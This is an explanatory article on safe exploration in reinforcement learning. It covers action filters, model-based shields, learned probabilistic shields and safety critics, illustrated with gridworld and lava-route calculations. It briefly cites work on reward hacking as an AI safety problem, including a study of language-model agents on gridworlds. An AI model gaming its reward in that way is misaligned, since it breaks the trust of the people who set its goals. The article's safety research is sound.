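# Safe exploration by filtering actions with learned safety estimates in gridworlds

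## Why exploration is dangerous and how an action filter works

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. At each time step, the agent is in some state, such as a position on a map, and takes one of the actions available in that state. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that rates the result. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state. Learning adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over the long run.

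The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and, for every state and action, the probability of landing in each possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. An agent that knew the whole MDP could compute a good policy before taking a single step. Usually the agent does not know it and has to find out what an action does by taking it. Since an untried action might be the best one available, the agent has to explore, which means it must sometimes take actions that do not look best given what it knows so far.

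Common exploration methods are crude. An epsilon-greedy agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it estimates to be best. An optimistic agent treats untried actions as good until experience shows otherwise, so it tends to try everything at least once.

### Errors that cannot be undone

Neither recipe accounts for danger. This hardly matters in a video game, because the game restarts. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, points out that optimism assumes later gains can offset early mistakes, which is false when a mistake is irrecoverable. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this criticism to nearly all of learning theory, where the usual results assume, explicitly or implicitly, that the learner can recover from any error. Under that assumption, early mistakes have little effect on the long-run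 average, but a self-driving car that has crashed can't make up for it by driving well afterwards.

The fatal choice also often comes well before the harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before the edge, and past a certain point no braking will help, although nothing bad has happened yet. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) calls such a state a dead end and defines it as one from which a bad outcome follows with probability one, whatever the agent does next. The paper takes the concept from earlier work on exploration and applies it to intensive care, where a patient in a dead end will die under every possible sequence of treatments.

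A toy gridworld called Life-Gate illustrates the practical difficulty. After entering a dead-end cell, the agent may wander for a random number of steps, still choosing actions, before it reaches a "death gate". A check that only looks for harm in the next cell therefore comes too late. The cells next to the dead ends matter most, since they may be the last place where the agent's choice can change the outcome.

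A state is a dead end only if harm is certain to follow, so a state from which harm follows nine times in ten does not count. The overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a wider category, "dangerous" states, for those from which harm is possible whatever the agent does. For example, a drone is in a dangerous state if an unlucky gust could push it into a building whichever way it steers.

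### Safe exploration as an alignment problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) includes safe exploration in a short list of practical safety problems, alongside reward hacking and robustness to distributional change. A reward signal does not solve the problem, because an agent that starts out ignorant learns of a penalty for harm by incurring it. Engineers usually hard-coded the avoidance instead, for instance by making a robot helicopter climb whenever it got too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues thought this worked when only a few things could go wrong and the designers knew them all, but doubted that it would work for an agent running a power grid. They also thought that an agent could often predict danger from very little knowledge, just as a person needs no expertise to see that buying a book about tigers is a safer way to learn about them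 than buying a tiger. Their suggestions included learning from demonstrations, exploring in simulation, asking a human, and using a model to check whether an action would take the agent out of a region known to be safe. The last of these is close to an action filter. They also asked for a suite of toy environments in which careless agents run into catastrophes that follow enough of a pattern for a clever agent to predict them.

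*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a test of safe exploration called island navigation. A robot on a small island receives +50 for reaching a goal cell and −1 for every step. Entering the water breaks the robot and ends the episode. At every step the agent is also told its distance to the nearest water, which it should keep above zero even while learning. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Rainbow began with entirely random moves and reduced them to one in a hundred over the first 900,000 steps. Neither algorithm had a mechanism for using the distance signal. Both learned to solve the task, so their final policies were fine, but both stepped into the water more than 100 times during training, and each of those steps would have broken a real robot.

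A gridworld of this kind has at most ten cells by ten, and the agent moves one cell at a time. Leike and colleagues chose grids because they make the learning problem easy and limit confounding factors, and because an algorithm that behaves unsafely in a grid is unlikely to behave safely in a harder environment. Grids are also useful for studying safety estimates. With a few dozen states and known probabilities, a researcher can compute the true risk of every action and compare it with the learned estimate, which nobody can do for a power grid because the true risks are unknown. However, an algorithm's success in a grid proves little about its safety in larger environments.

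How much a grid tests also depends on what the agent already knows. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave text versions of the same grids to four language models, with no training on the task and no description of the rules. On island navigation, the models averaged between 43.7 and 46.0 points, against an approximate maximum of 45. They had, in effect, already learned about the danger from text. Such knowledge removes much of the need for dangerous exploration where it applies, but the same models scored far below the maximum on another grid in the suite, where lava blocks the way and its position changes. An agent that starts without such knowledge, or whose knowledge does not cover the hazard, still faces the exploration problem posed in 2017.

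### The filter loop

An action filter stops some actions before the environment carries them out. The simplest filter works as follows at each time step.

1. The agent observes the current state s.
2. A scoring function gives every available action a a safety estimate q(s, a). Typically this is the estimated probability that no harm will occur within the next h steps, where h is the horizon.
3. The filter drops every action whose estimate is below a fixed threshold τ.
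4. The agent chooses among the remaining actions according to its policy.
5. The environment carries out the chosen action and returns a reward and a new state.
6. The agent updates its policy from what happened, and the loop starts again.

Much of the literature states this in terms of risk instead of safety. A threshold of 0.99 on the probability of staying safe is the same as a cap of 0.01 on the probability of harm.

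In step 4 the policy's probabilities no longer add up to one, since some of its actions have gone. The standard repair, which Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out formally, is to divide by what is left:

π′(a | s) = π(a | s) / (sum of π(b | s) over all actions b that passed)

Suppose the policy gives "up" a probability of 0.50, "right" 0.30, "left" 0.15 and "down" 0.05, and only "up" fails the test. The other three add up to 0.50, so dividing each by 0.50 gives new probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The permitted actions keep their relative probabilities, and the filter does not favour the safer ones among them. With a threshold of 0.90, it treats an action that scores 0.91 the same as one that scores 1.00.

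Sometimes no action passes the filter, so the designer needs a fallback. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* mentions two: a fixed emergency action, such as braking or landing, and the safest action available.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents trained with and without a filter in a small grid with slippery ground and lava. The filters capped risk at 0.01 or 0.001 and had the correct probabilities, which made their task easier. The filtered agents reached high reward early, with few violations. The unfiltered agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training.

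### Removing an action or replacing it

The loop above removes actions before the agent chooses. A designer can also let the agent choose freely, check the choice, and replace it if it fails. Alshiekh and colleagues described both arrangements in 2017. Later researchers usually call removal "pre-shielding" (or "masking") and replacement "post-shielding". The replacement can be a random permitted action, a fixed failsafe, or the permitted action closest to the original one. Closeness makes more sense for a steering angle than for moves in a grid, where it is unclear whether "left" or "down" is closer to "up".

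The two arrangements can be equally safe. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) derives both from one set of permitted actions. Removal disables every action outside the set, while replacement keeps the proposed action if it is in the set and otherwise offers the alternatives. But they affect learning differently. If the filter in the last example replaces "up" with a permitted action drawn at random, the 0.50 probability of "up" is split evenly among the other three actions. Their probabilities become about 0.47, 0.32 and 0.22, compared with 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 under removal. Random replacement makes the agent explore more and follow its own preferences less.

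Replacement also complicates step 6, because the reward may follow an action the agent did not choose. Suppose the agent proposes "up", the filter carries out "right" and a reward arrives. Crediting "up" teaches the agent something false about "up". Crediting "right" is accurate, but Krasowski and colleagues explain that some algorithms, called "on-policy", are designed to learn only from choices made by the current policy, which did not choose "right". Leike and colleagues ran into the same issue in a grid where an off-switch overrides the agent's moves. Their result for Rainbow depended on updating from the move the agent actually made, which required a change to their code. Removal avoids this problem because the chosen action and the executed action are the same.

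Removal only works with a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, whereas replacement works with almost any algorithm. Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor, and found that all were safe and that replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Those tasks have continuous controls, so a filter can't score every possible action. A grid has about four actions per cell, so a filter can easily score them all, which makes the argument for removal stronger.

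### Four steps beside the lava

An invented example shows the difficulty with the threshold. An agent at a fork can take either of two routes to the goal. The short route takes four steps along the edge of a lava field. On each step the agent has a 0.05 chance of slipping in and being destroyed, and it cannot turn back once it has started. The long route takes six steps over firm ground and carries no risk.

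Suppose the safety estimate has a horizon of one step. Every step beside the lava then scores 0.95. A filter with a threshold of 0.95, or anything lower, lets all four through. But to reach the goal the agent has to survive all four, and since the slips are independent the probabilities multiply:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95^4 ≈ 0.815

So the route is only 81.5% safe, even though each step is 95% safe. If a thousand agents took it, about 50 would fall in on the first step and slightly fewer on each later step, for a total of about 185. A designer who set the threshold at 0.95, hoping to lose at most 5% of agents, would lose about 18.5%.

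Each estimate here is exactly right, but it covers the risk of only one step, and the designer cares about the whole trip. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that this problem is general: filters that check risk state by state, including the standard ones for probabilistic safety, do not bound the risk of the whole run.

Most agents that enter the cells beside the lava reach the goal, so these cells aren't dead ends either. But they resemble dead ends in that an agent can't turn back, so the important choice is at the fork. After one step along the edge, the agent still faces three slippery steps, and no filter can offer it a safer action. With an estimate that covers the whole route, a filter could detect the risk at the fork, provided there is some way to get such an estimate.

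### Where researchers disagree

Researchers differ over where that estimate should come from. Some compute it from a model of the environment and a formal definition of safety; a filter built this way is called a shield. Others, when no model exists, train a safety critic on records of past failures to predict the probability of future harm after each action. A third group trains only on trajectories (sequences of an agent's states and actions) without failures, to avoid having to collect failures. Still others build safety into the policy itself instead of using a filter.

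Three questions are disputed across these positions: what a threshold guarantees when the probability it is applied to is learned, what happens in situations absent from the data, and how much task performance an agent loses when a filter blocks actions.

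## Computing the safety of actions from a model of the environment

A shield computes its safety estimates from a model of the environment and a formal definition of harm, so every action has an estimate before the agent takes its first step.

Supporters of shields argue that a filter deserves trust only if its estimates follow from the environment's dynamics. They have a good case, because nobody can show that a neural network trained on past runs gives the right estimate for a cell that rarely came up in those runs, even if it does. A shield derives its estimates from a model of the environment and a definition of harm. If both are correct, the estimates are correct in every state of the model, including states no agent has entered. If an estimate is wrong, one of the two inputs is wrong, and an engineer can inspect both.

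A shield can also identify dangerous actions without any accidents to learn from. If the model includes slippery ground next to lava, the computation flags a risky step there even if no agent has ever fallen in. The protection doesn't depend on how much the agent has learned, because the shield restricts trained and untrained policies in the same way.

The model can be much simpler than the task, because it only has to cover what affects safety. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a delivery drone whose shield can ignore the temperature and the destination, since neither affects whether the drone hits a building. The designer has to know how wind moves the drone, but the agent can still find the fastest route by trial and error.

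The guarantee holds only for the model, so if the model omits a hazard, the shield will let the agent walk into it.

### From absolute to probabilistic shields

Shields began as a way to keep software and hardware controllers within their specifications, and Alshiekh and colleagues brought them to reinforcement learning. They treated the environment as an opponent that may respond in any way the model permits. The computation starts with a list of the harmful states and works backwards. It repeatedly adds every state where, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond in a way that leads to a state already on the list. Once the list stops growing, an agent in any state not on it can stay safe forever. The shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to states that are not on the list.

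One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second. Outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because 6 litres could flow in over those three seconds while nothing might flow out. This limit is computed from the model rather than written into the rules. The model contains no probabilities and leaves out the heater's energy use, which the agent was supposed to learn about.

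Worst-case reasoning of this kind fails where no action rules out harm. If every step on an icy path could end in the lava, a shield that demands certainty blocks every action there. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore allows some risk. It computes the lowest probability of harm that the agent could achieve after each action, and blocks the actions that are much worse than the safest one. An action stays available if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ at 0.5 and a safest action that carries a risk of 0.02, the shield permits risks up to 0.04. But if the safest action carries no risk, the rule blocks every action that carries any, unless δ is zero. A fixed threshold avoids this, and the more recent shields described below use one.

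Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, where the agent collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. They estimated how the ghosts move by observing them in small mazes. The dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the agent, so they left them out of the model, which cut it from about 10^50 states to about 10^12. The shield had a horizon of ten steps. Over 300 training episodes in the smallest maze, with one ghost, the agent won 4% of games without the shield and 84% with it. The shield raised the share from 4% to 40% with two ghosts, and from 1% to 7% with three. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent never won with or without the shield, although it scored far better with it. The ten-step horizon was too short to foresee that the ghosts would surround the agent. Computing the shield for that maze took about five and a half hours.

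### Safety over several steps

To extend an estimate beyond the next step, let q(s, a, h) be the probability that the agent avoids harm for the next h steps if it takes action a in state s and from then on acts as safely as it can. Let v(s, h) be the same probability before it has chosen an action. These four rules define both:

- v(s, h) = 0 if s is harmful, for every h
- v(s, 0) = 1 if s is not harmful
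- q(s, a, h) = the sum, over all possible next states s′, of P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′, h − 1)
- v(s, h) = the largest q(s, a, h) over all actions a, if s is not harmful and h is at least 1

The third rule averages how safe the agent could be from each possible next state with one step fewer to go, weighted by that state's probability. A program can therefore compute all the values for one step, use them to get the values for two steps, and so on up to h. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, write the same recursion backwards in time, from the final step to the first. The computation grows in proportion to the number of states, actions and steps, so it is easy in a small grid.

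The filter then keeps an action if q(s, a, h) is at least 1 − θ, where θ is the highest risk the designer accepts. With θ at 0.1, an action needs an estimate of at least 0.9.

The lava example from the previous section, with its four slippery steps at a risk of 0.05 each, shows how much the safety estimate depends on the horizon h. An agent with one slippery step left has a 0.95 chance of surviving. The chance is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 with two steps left, about 0.857 with three, and about 0.815 at the fork, where all four remain. If h is shorter than the route, the computation stops after h steps and counts the agent as safe if it has survived that long.

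| Horizon | Estimate for entering the short route | Does it pass at θ = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes |
| 2 | 0.9025 | yes |
| 3 | 0.857 | no |
| 4 or more | 0.815 | no |

With a horizon of two, the filter allows a route that kills the agent 18.5% of the time. Increasing the horizon to three, with the same lava and the same designer-chosen risk tolerance, makes it take a longer route instead.

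Jansen and colleagues give two reasons to compute safety over a finite horizon. First, in many environments some accident is certain to happen eventually, so over an infinite horizon every action would fail the test. Second, a model is only an approximation, and its errors accumulate as the horizon grows. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests natural choices for the horizon, such as the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

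The recursion also assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current step, but nothing forces it to. This is one reason why limiting the risk at each step does not necessarily bound the risk of a whole episode, as Heck and colleagues show.

### When every action fails the test

An agent that has somehow taken the first step along the lava can only continue. With a horizon of three or more, the safety estimate for continuing is 0.857, which fails the filter's safety check, so the filter has to use its fallback.

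*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses a fallback with a second parameter, κ. If no action's estimated safety reaches 1 − θ, the shield permits every action whose estimate is within κ of the highest. For example, when three actions score 0.840, 0.835 and 0.700 and θ is 0.1, none reaches the threshold of 0.9. With κ at 0.01, the first two stay available. With κ at zero, only the safest action remains, which is the fallback built into the software from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. A small positive κ leaves the agent some choice, so it can still learn when its options are about equally bad.

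The fallback permits the best available action, whether it scores 0.89 or 0.09. The threshold therefore means little in a run where the shield mostly relies on the fallback, so it is useful that Brorholt and colleagues recorded how often that happened.

### Experiments with a correct model

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* tests shields on grids in favourable conditions, because the software generates the model from the definition of the environment and the two therefore match by construction. In the slippery lava grid from the previous section, the agent receives +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for slipping into the lava. On a slippery tile, it has a 0.1 chance of sliding north or south, depending on how the tile tilts. The two risk caps, 0.01 and 0.001, applied over an unlimited horizon, and the results are averages over five training runs.

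In effect, each cap imposed a minimum distance from the lava. The unshielded agent also had an incentive to keep its distance, since it lost a point for each fall, but it still fell in.

A second grid contained a patrolling opponent. The shield was computed as if the opponent could move in the worst possible way, and it blocked any action that risked capture. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid it effectively, and its reward stayed low. Avoiding capture was the hard part of the task, and because the shield handled it, the agent only had to learn the way to the goal.

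*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar test with a simulated drone flying between buildings, where wind had a 5% chance of pushing it off course at each step. The shields had a horizon of 20 steps and risk caps of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower caps led to fewer violations. With a cap of 0.03 or 0.05, the drone learned faster and collected more reward than with a cap of 0 or no shield. The cap of 0 forced it to fly around a building, while the other two let it pass between the buildings, slightly farther from them than the unshielded drone flew.

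All these grids are small, and the software used in the 2026 experiments can only handle small problems because it has to list every state. The more serious limitation is that every shield used the true probabilities.

### Learning the probabilities during exploration

Designers rarely have an exact model of the environment. An agent explores because nobody knows exactly what its actions do, so a method that requires exact slip probabilities in advance seems to assume that much of the problem is already solved. Supporters of shields reply that a program can estimate the probabilities from data, but if the designer computes the shield only after the agent has collected that data, the agent has no protection while collecting it.

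Brorholt and colleagues studied the case where the designer knows the transition graph, meaning which states exist and which outcomes each action can have, but not how probable the outcomes are. In the lava grid, the designer would know that a step on the ice can end in the lava, but not whether this happens one time in 20 or one time in 2,000. The designer also has no simulator that can place the agent in any chosen state, so the agent has to begin every episode at the start, and each violation counts as a real one.

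The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of how good each action is in each state. Meanwhile, the program counts how often each action has led to each outcome. Every 1,000 episodes, it uses these counts to re-estimate the probabilities and computes a new shield from them.

Because the counts are finite, most of the estimates are intervals. Suppose the estimated risk of an action is between 10% and 30%, and the designer accepts a risk of up to 20%. A pessimistic shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the 10% figure and permits it. When the risk is computed over several steps, at each stage of the recursion the pessimistic shield uses the probabilities within the intervals that make harm most likely, and the optimistic shield uses those that make it least likely.

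Brorholt and colleagues compared three estimators. The first, PAC (for "probably approximately correct"), produces intervals wide enough to contain all the true probabilities at once with a chosen confidence, here 90%, but it needs a lot of data. The second updates its intervals so that they become useful sooner, but it lacks that guarantee. The third gives a single number for each probability instead of an interval. By default, the experiments used the second estimator with a pessimistic shield, θ at 0.05, κ at 0.01 and a horizon of 100 steps.

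There were five environments:

- In "aircraft" (1,665 states), the agent must keep a vertical distance from another plane, which changes altitude at random.
- In "antlion" (400 states), an ant walks round a predator to reach a goal, and is more likely to slip towards the predator the closer it gets.
- In "sinkholes" (400 states), several goals with different rewards lie among holes, and the agent may slip in a random direction.
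- In "crossroads" (202 states), the agent chooses once between two roads and then follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other pays more but can end in harm.
- In "gravity" (2,000 states), the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in. Later checkpoints are more dangerous.

The researchers ran 21 configurations, each 100 times. For comparison, they trained an unshielded agent that received a penalty for each violation, and an agent with a shield computed from the true probabilities.

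In most of the environments, the learned shield allowed about as many violations during training as the shield with the true probabilities. This is good evidence that not knowing the probabilities need not be a serious obstacle when the graph is known. The unshielded agent was generally less safe, especially in "crossroads" and "gravity", where frequent rewards outweighed a heavy penalty for harm.

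The learned shield took some time to become useful. During the first 1,000 episodes, nearly every action looked unsafe, so the pessimistic shield mostly used its fallback. After one or two updates, the ordinary threshold applied most of the time, except in "aircraft", where the other plane's random movement took more data to learn. The first update also temporarily lowered the reward in three environments, because the agent's policy no longer suited the set of permitted actions.

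### The effect of the horizon

Brorholt and colleagues also varied the horizon from 6 to 200 steps. The table gives results for the final policies in two of the environments. "Unsafe" is the percentage of episodes that end in harm.

| Horizon | Crossroads: unsafe | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
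| 50 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 150 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 2.5% | 3.81 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

In "crossroads", the shield made no difference with horizons up to 75 steps and prevented all harm with horizons of 100 or more. The danger must lie mostly near the end of the risky road. If it were spread evenly, about 32% of agents would come to harm within 75 steps, and a shield with a cap of 5% would have blocked the road. As in the lava example, but on a larger scale, the 5% cap protected no agents when the harm lay beyond the horizon.

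"Gravity" has no such cut-off. Each extension of the horizon made the policy safer but reduced its reward, which fell from 24.61 to 1.24 over the whole range. With a horizon of 200 steps, the agent was safe mainly because it earned almost nothing. A designer who knew only the graph would have no obvious way to choose the right horizon in advance.

The horizon had little effect on safety in "antlion" and "sinkholes", where between 3.1% and 4.9% of episodes were unsafe. Longer horizons changed nothing in "aircraft" because its episodes last only 20 steps. In that environment, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe, well above the nominal limit of 5%. The shield relied mostly on its fallback there, which does not enforce that limit.

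### How a pessimistic shield can stay wrong

Brorholt and colleagues found that a learned shield can keep blocking safe actions even as the agent explores. A pessimistic shield uses the worst value in each action's interval. That value is bad both for actions that have proved dangerous and for actions that the agent has never tried, so the shield blocks both. Unblocking a safe action requires data to narrow its interval, but the agent collects no data about actions it never takes. Large parts of the grid can therefore stay closed even though they are safe.

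They addressed this by letting exploration bypass the shield. On one step in 20, the agent takes a random action chosen from all actions, including those the shield forbids. When they restricted these random steps to permitted actions, the agent stopped trying new things once the shield had found one acceptable route. That route was good enough in some environments, but in "antlion" and "gravity" the restriction kept the agent from finding better ones. Because nothing stops the agent from walking into the lava on an unrestricted random step, the method reduces violations during training but can't rule them out, even with a perfect estimate of every probability.

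Pessimism can also make the final policy less safe. This happened in "aircraft", and can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose the agent has often flown a route with a true risk of 8%, and its interval for that risk is 7% to 10%. An alternative has a true risk of 2%, but the agent has hardly tried it, so its interval is 0% to 60%. The pessimistic safety estimates are 0.90 for the familiar route and 0.40 for the alternative. With θ at 0.05 both fail, so the fallback applies and permits only the familiar route. The agent then flies that route even more often, which narrows its interval further and widens the gap between the two estimates. An optimistic shield would have let the agent try the alternative, and would have blocked it only if experience showed it to be dangerous.

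Single-number estimates can cause the same trouble. In a sample run of "antlion", the agent using them hardly left the area around its starting point in 10,000 episodes. This is probably because the estimator starts by treating every possible outcome as if it had already occurred nine times. If an untried action has two possible outcomes and one is harmful, its estimated risk is 50%. It then takes 162 harmless attempts to bring the estimate down to 5%.

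How often the shield was updated also mattered, but no single interval was best in all five environments. In "antlion", updating every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised the share of unsafe episodes from 4.5% to 9.7% and turned the reward from positive to negative. In "gravity", the same change cut unsafe episodes from 3.9% to zero, but the reward fell from 8.27 to −2.32.

### A guarantee from samples

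Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also use intervals and assume the worst values in them, but they prove a much stronger guarantee for a shield built from learned probabilities. With a confidence that the designer chooses (95% in their experiments), every policy that the shield permits keeps the probability of harm over the entire run below the cap in the real environment. They also bound how much less reward the agent can earn with the shield than with the best safe policy.

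Brorholt and colleagues' shield provides no such guarantee. It considers only the current state and ignores risks the agent has already taken, its default intervals may not contain the true probabilities, and random exploration bypasses it.

To bound the risk of a whole run, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give the agent a violation budget, the probability of harm allowed over the rest of the run. At each step, the shield assigns a new budget to every state the agent might reach next. The average of these budgets, under the worst probabilities in the intervals, must not exceed the current budget. Each state's budget must also be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state.

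The shield also limits how often the agent may choose an action, rather than removing it. At the lava fork, suppose the probabilities are known exactly and the budget is 0.1. The short route carries a risk of 0.185, so the agent cannot always take it, but it can take it 53% of the time and the safe route otherwise, because 0.53 × 0.185 is about 0.098. A filter with a threshold of 0.9 and a long enough horizon would forbid the short route altogether.

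This guarantee requires a lot of data. Suppose a step can end in lava but never does. With the paper's type of interval and 95% confidence in that single estimate, the agent must take the step 72 times without an accident before the upper limit on the risk falls below 5%. For 95% confidence in all the intervals of a model with 1,000 transitions, the designer has to divide the allowance for error among them, which raises the number of trials to 207. If the graph is also unknown, no number of trials can show that an outcome is impossible, so the designer has to assume a minimum probability for any outcome that can occur.

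Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. In one of their environments, a 15-by-15 grid with bombs and five actions, 20,000 samples per action would total more than 22 million. The samples came from a simulator, where hitting a bomb does no damage, but a real robot would risk damage each time it sampled a step beside a hazard. The method therefore shows how to build a trustworthy shield from data, but does not address how an agent could collect that data safely. Brorholt and colleagues gave up the guarantee in order to address that problem.

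In experiments on the bomb grid, Pac-Man and a data-streaming task, the robust shields met the required level of safety. Shields built from single-number estimates often missed it when the number of samples was small or moderate, even while their agents earned high rewards. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide for any shield to meet the requirement, as in a version of Pac-Man with slippery controls. The experiments were small, with three training runs per setting and 15 evaluation episodes, which is too few to distinguish 95% safety from 90%. In several tasks the required level was only 50%. The proof therefore supports the method much better than the experiments do.

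Hashimoto and colleagues extend the idea to environments with continuous states, where an agent can't sample every state. They assume that the designer can describe each state and action by a known set of features, and that the transition probabilities are linear in those features. The agent can then use data from one state to estimate transitions from others. Their recursion uses a conservative lower bound on safety at each stage, and their proof requires an independent dataset for every stage. An agent that repeatedly updates the shield with its own reused experience does not meet that requirement, and they describe this procedure as a practical template without a full guarantee.

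They also compare what different methods need before learning begins. Ordinary shields need a model of whatever affects safety. Methods that rescue the agent from danger need a recovery policy or a way to reset the environment. Methods that gradually expand a safe region need an initial region known to be safe. Their own method needs the features and an initial safe set of states.

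## Learning the safety estimate from past failures

Every shield in the previous section needed some prior knowledge of the environment. Many designers have none but can still recognise a failure. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) point out that it is easy to tell when a walking robot has fallen, but hard to specify in advance what will make it fall. Their program learns this from earlier falls.

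Proponents also argue that an agent need not repeat the same harmful failure each time its task changes. An agent that receives a penalty for falling learns about the danger only as part of one task, but a safety estimate learned separately from the reward can still protect it in a new one. The estimate can also be learned from failures that cause less new harm than failing at the real task, such as those in a simulator, a supervised session with a slow-moving robot, or records of past car accidents.

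### The safety critic

A safety critic is a learned function Q(s, a) that predicts the probability of a future failure if the agent takes action a in state s. High values mean danger, so the filter keeps the actions whose value is at most some cap ε. Srinivasan and colleagues discount distant failures: a failure n steps ahead counts as γ^n instead of 1, where γ is a number slightly below 1. The critic should satisfy a Bellman equation, which defines each value through the values one step later:

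- Q(s, a) = 1 if s is a failure state
- Q(s, a) = γ × the average of Q(s′, a′) otherwise

The average covers the possible next states s′ and the actions a′ that the policy might take there. An agent without a model can't compute it, so it corrects its old estimate a little after every step:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × γ × Q(s′, a′)

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and all estimates start at zero. An agent takes the lava route from the earlier example and falls in on the last of its four steps. The estimate for that step becomes 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09. On a later trip, another agent survives the third step and faces the last one. The estimate for the third step becomes 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.0081.

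The estimate for the last step is now twice what it should be, and the estimate for the third step is about a tenth of what it should be. It will take at least two more updates to raise the estimate at the fork, where the agent can still choose the other route. One fall is therefore not enough to make the filter block the lava route, and several agents may die before the estimate at the fork is high enough.

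After many trips, and with a learning rate that shrinks over time, the estimates settle at the values in the right-hand column:

| Slippery steps left | True risk | Discounted estimate (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.098 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 0.116 |
| 4 | 0.185 | 0.144 |

A filter with a cap of 0.15 would allow this route, although 18.5% of the agents that take it die. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, note that the discounted risk never exceeds the true risk, so discounting can only make the filter more permissive. With γ at 0.99, the estimate at the fork would be 0.181 and the same filter would block the route.

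Some critics use a fixed horizon instead of a discount. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, label each recorded state by whether a failure followed within the next H steps, and train the critic to predict this label. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot that was trained on flat ground and then given stronger pushes on both flat and uneven ground. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious, so the filter intervened too much and performance fell. Unlike a shield, a critic learns from noisier labels as the horizon grows, because a failure 50 steps later may have little to do with the current state.

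### The estimate depends on what the agent does next

Every safety estimate depends on the policy that chooses a′ in the Bellman equation. For example, the step that leads up to the fork is harmless in itself. If the agent then picks a route at random, the step has a risk of 0.185 / 2, or about 0.09, without discounting. If the agent always takes the long route, the risk is zero. With a cap of 0.05, the filter would block the step under the first policy and permit it under the second.

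A shield evaluates each action as if the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, but a critic learns from what the agent actually did, which was mostly random early in training. Srinivasan and colleagues found that a critic trained on all of this experience may be too pessimistic, because even a cautious action looks dangerous when reckless ones tend to follow it. They therefore train the critic on runs in which it already filters the actions. This makes its estimates less pessimistic, which in turn improves the filter.

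Fiorino, Naeem and colleagues (2024), in *Defining a Metric-Driven Approach for Learning Hazardous Situations*, deliberately assume that the agent acts at random. Their hazard indicator is the probability that an agent in a given state reaches a failure state within a fixed number of random steps. Their grid experiments use three steps and a grid with 10 rows and 6 columns. In the simplest case, one cell is a failure state and each of the four moves has a probability of 0.25.

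From the cell directly below the failure cell, the agent can fail by moving up, with probability 0.25. It can also fail by any of five three-step paths, such as right, left, up, each with probability 0.25^3, or about 0.016. The indicator is therefore 0.25 + 5 × 0.016, or about 0.33. The same method gives 0.125 for a cell diagonal to the failure cell and 0.0625 for a cell two steps below it.

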